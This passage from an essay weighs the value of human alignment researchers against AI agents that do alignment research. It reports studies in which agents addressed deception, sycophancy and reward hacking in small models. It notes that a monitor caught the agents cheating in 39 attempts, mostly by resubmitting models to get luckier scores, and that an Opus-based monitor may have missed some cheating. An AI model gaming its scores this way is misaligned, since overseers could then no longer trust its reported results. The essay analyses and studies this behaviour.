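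On Christiano's estimates, avoiding the three topics would give up at least 16% of the benefit of safety research. It would prevent harm equal to at most 10% of that benefit, even if those topics caused all the side effects. Avoiding the worst topics could still be worthwhile if side effects are much larger than he thinks. Avoiding particular projects should give up much less benefit than avoiding whole topics, provided that researchers can tell in advance which projects are risky.

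### Agents that do alignment research

The value of another researcher also depends on whether AI could do her work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

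Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. It then saw its score and tried again, and the agents shared their results. They couldn't see the test questions or train the model to copy a stronger one. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

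For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would close 0.45/0.6 = 75% of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a geometric mean of 30%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 50%.

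According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them did better than the untrained models in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

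For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the best of about 150 agent attempts closed 85% of the gap, while six people's proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

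An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours, though the agents' figure excludes the cost of the chips and of building the benchmarks.

In another test, agents using the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and both figures cover only the ten faults.

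A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

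### What is one more human researcher worth?

Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had more promising directions than people to work on them, which suggests that another researcher would be valuable. But their agents outperformed humans on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. If agents can do such work for a few dollars, the shortage of people matters less on problems where a computer can score the answer.

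Human guidance didn't seem to help on those problems either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

This affects how to divide human effort between research and governance. If agents multiplied each human researcher's output by ten, value would be 10R × G and the best split of human effort would still be 5 and 5. But if they added 50 units of research without human help, value would be (R + 50) × G and all ten human units should go to governance, which would give 500, compared with 275 for an even split. The political-will post predicts something like the second case, because AI can speed up research but people still have to persuade one another.

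Other research is much harder to hand over to AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment depends on judgements that nobody can easily check. Researchers can't give a powerful AI the chance to do great harm and see what happens, so they have to judge from safer tests how it would behave, then combine the results into an overall estimate of risk. A hundred experiments by copies of one model may share the same mistake, and a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Humans make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest.

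*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) found that people still help agents decide what to measure. Li and colleagues asked agents at Meta to create difficult benchmarks for AI researchers. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the benchmark that an agent designed alone, which was far too easy. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83% when a human had given the agent a one-sentence goal, and 66% when the human had supplied detailed instructions and sources. On a second benchmark, detailed guidance lowered the score less, from 91% to 84%. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and Li and colleagues expect agents to need less help as they improve.

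The two findings are consistent because agents can search for a training method only after somebody has built a good test. A person who spends next year trying methods against existing benchmarks will probably add little that agents couldn't, but one who finds a dangerous fault that no benchmark measures could give agents thousands of hours of useful work. She may have less time than she expects. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, since some faults appear only after days of work while progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If agents speed up capabilities research more than safety research, they shorten the period in which her work can help, and slowing AI development becomes more valuable.
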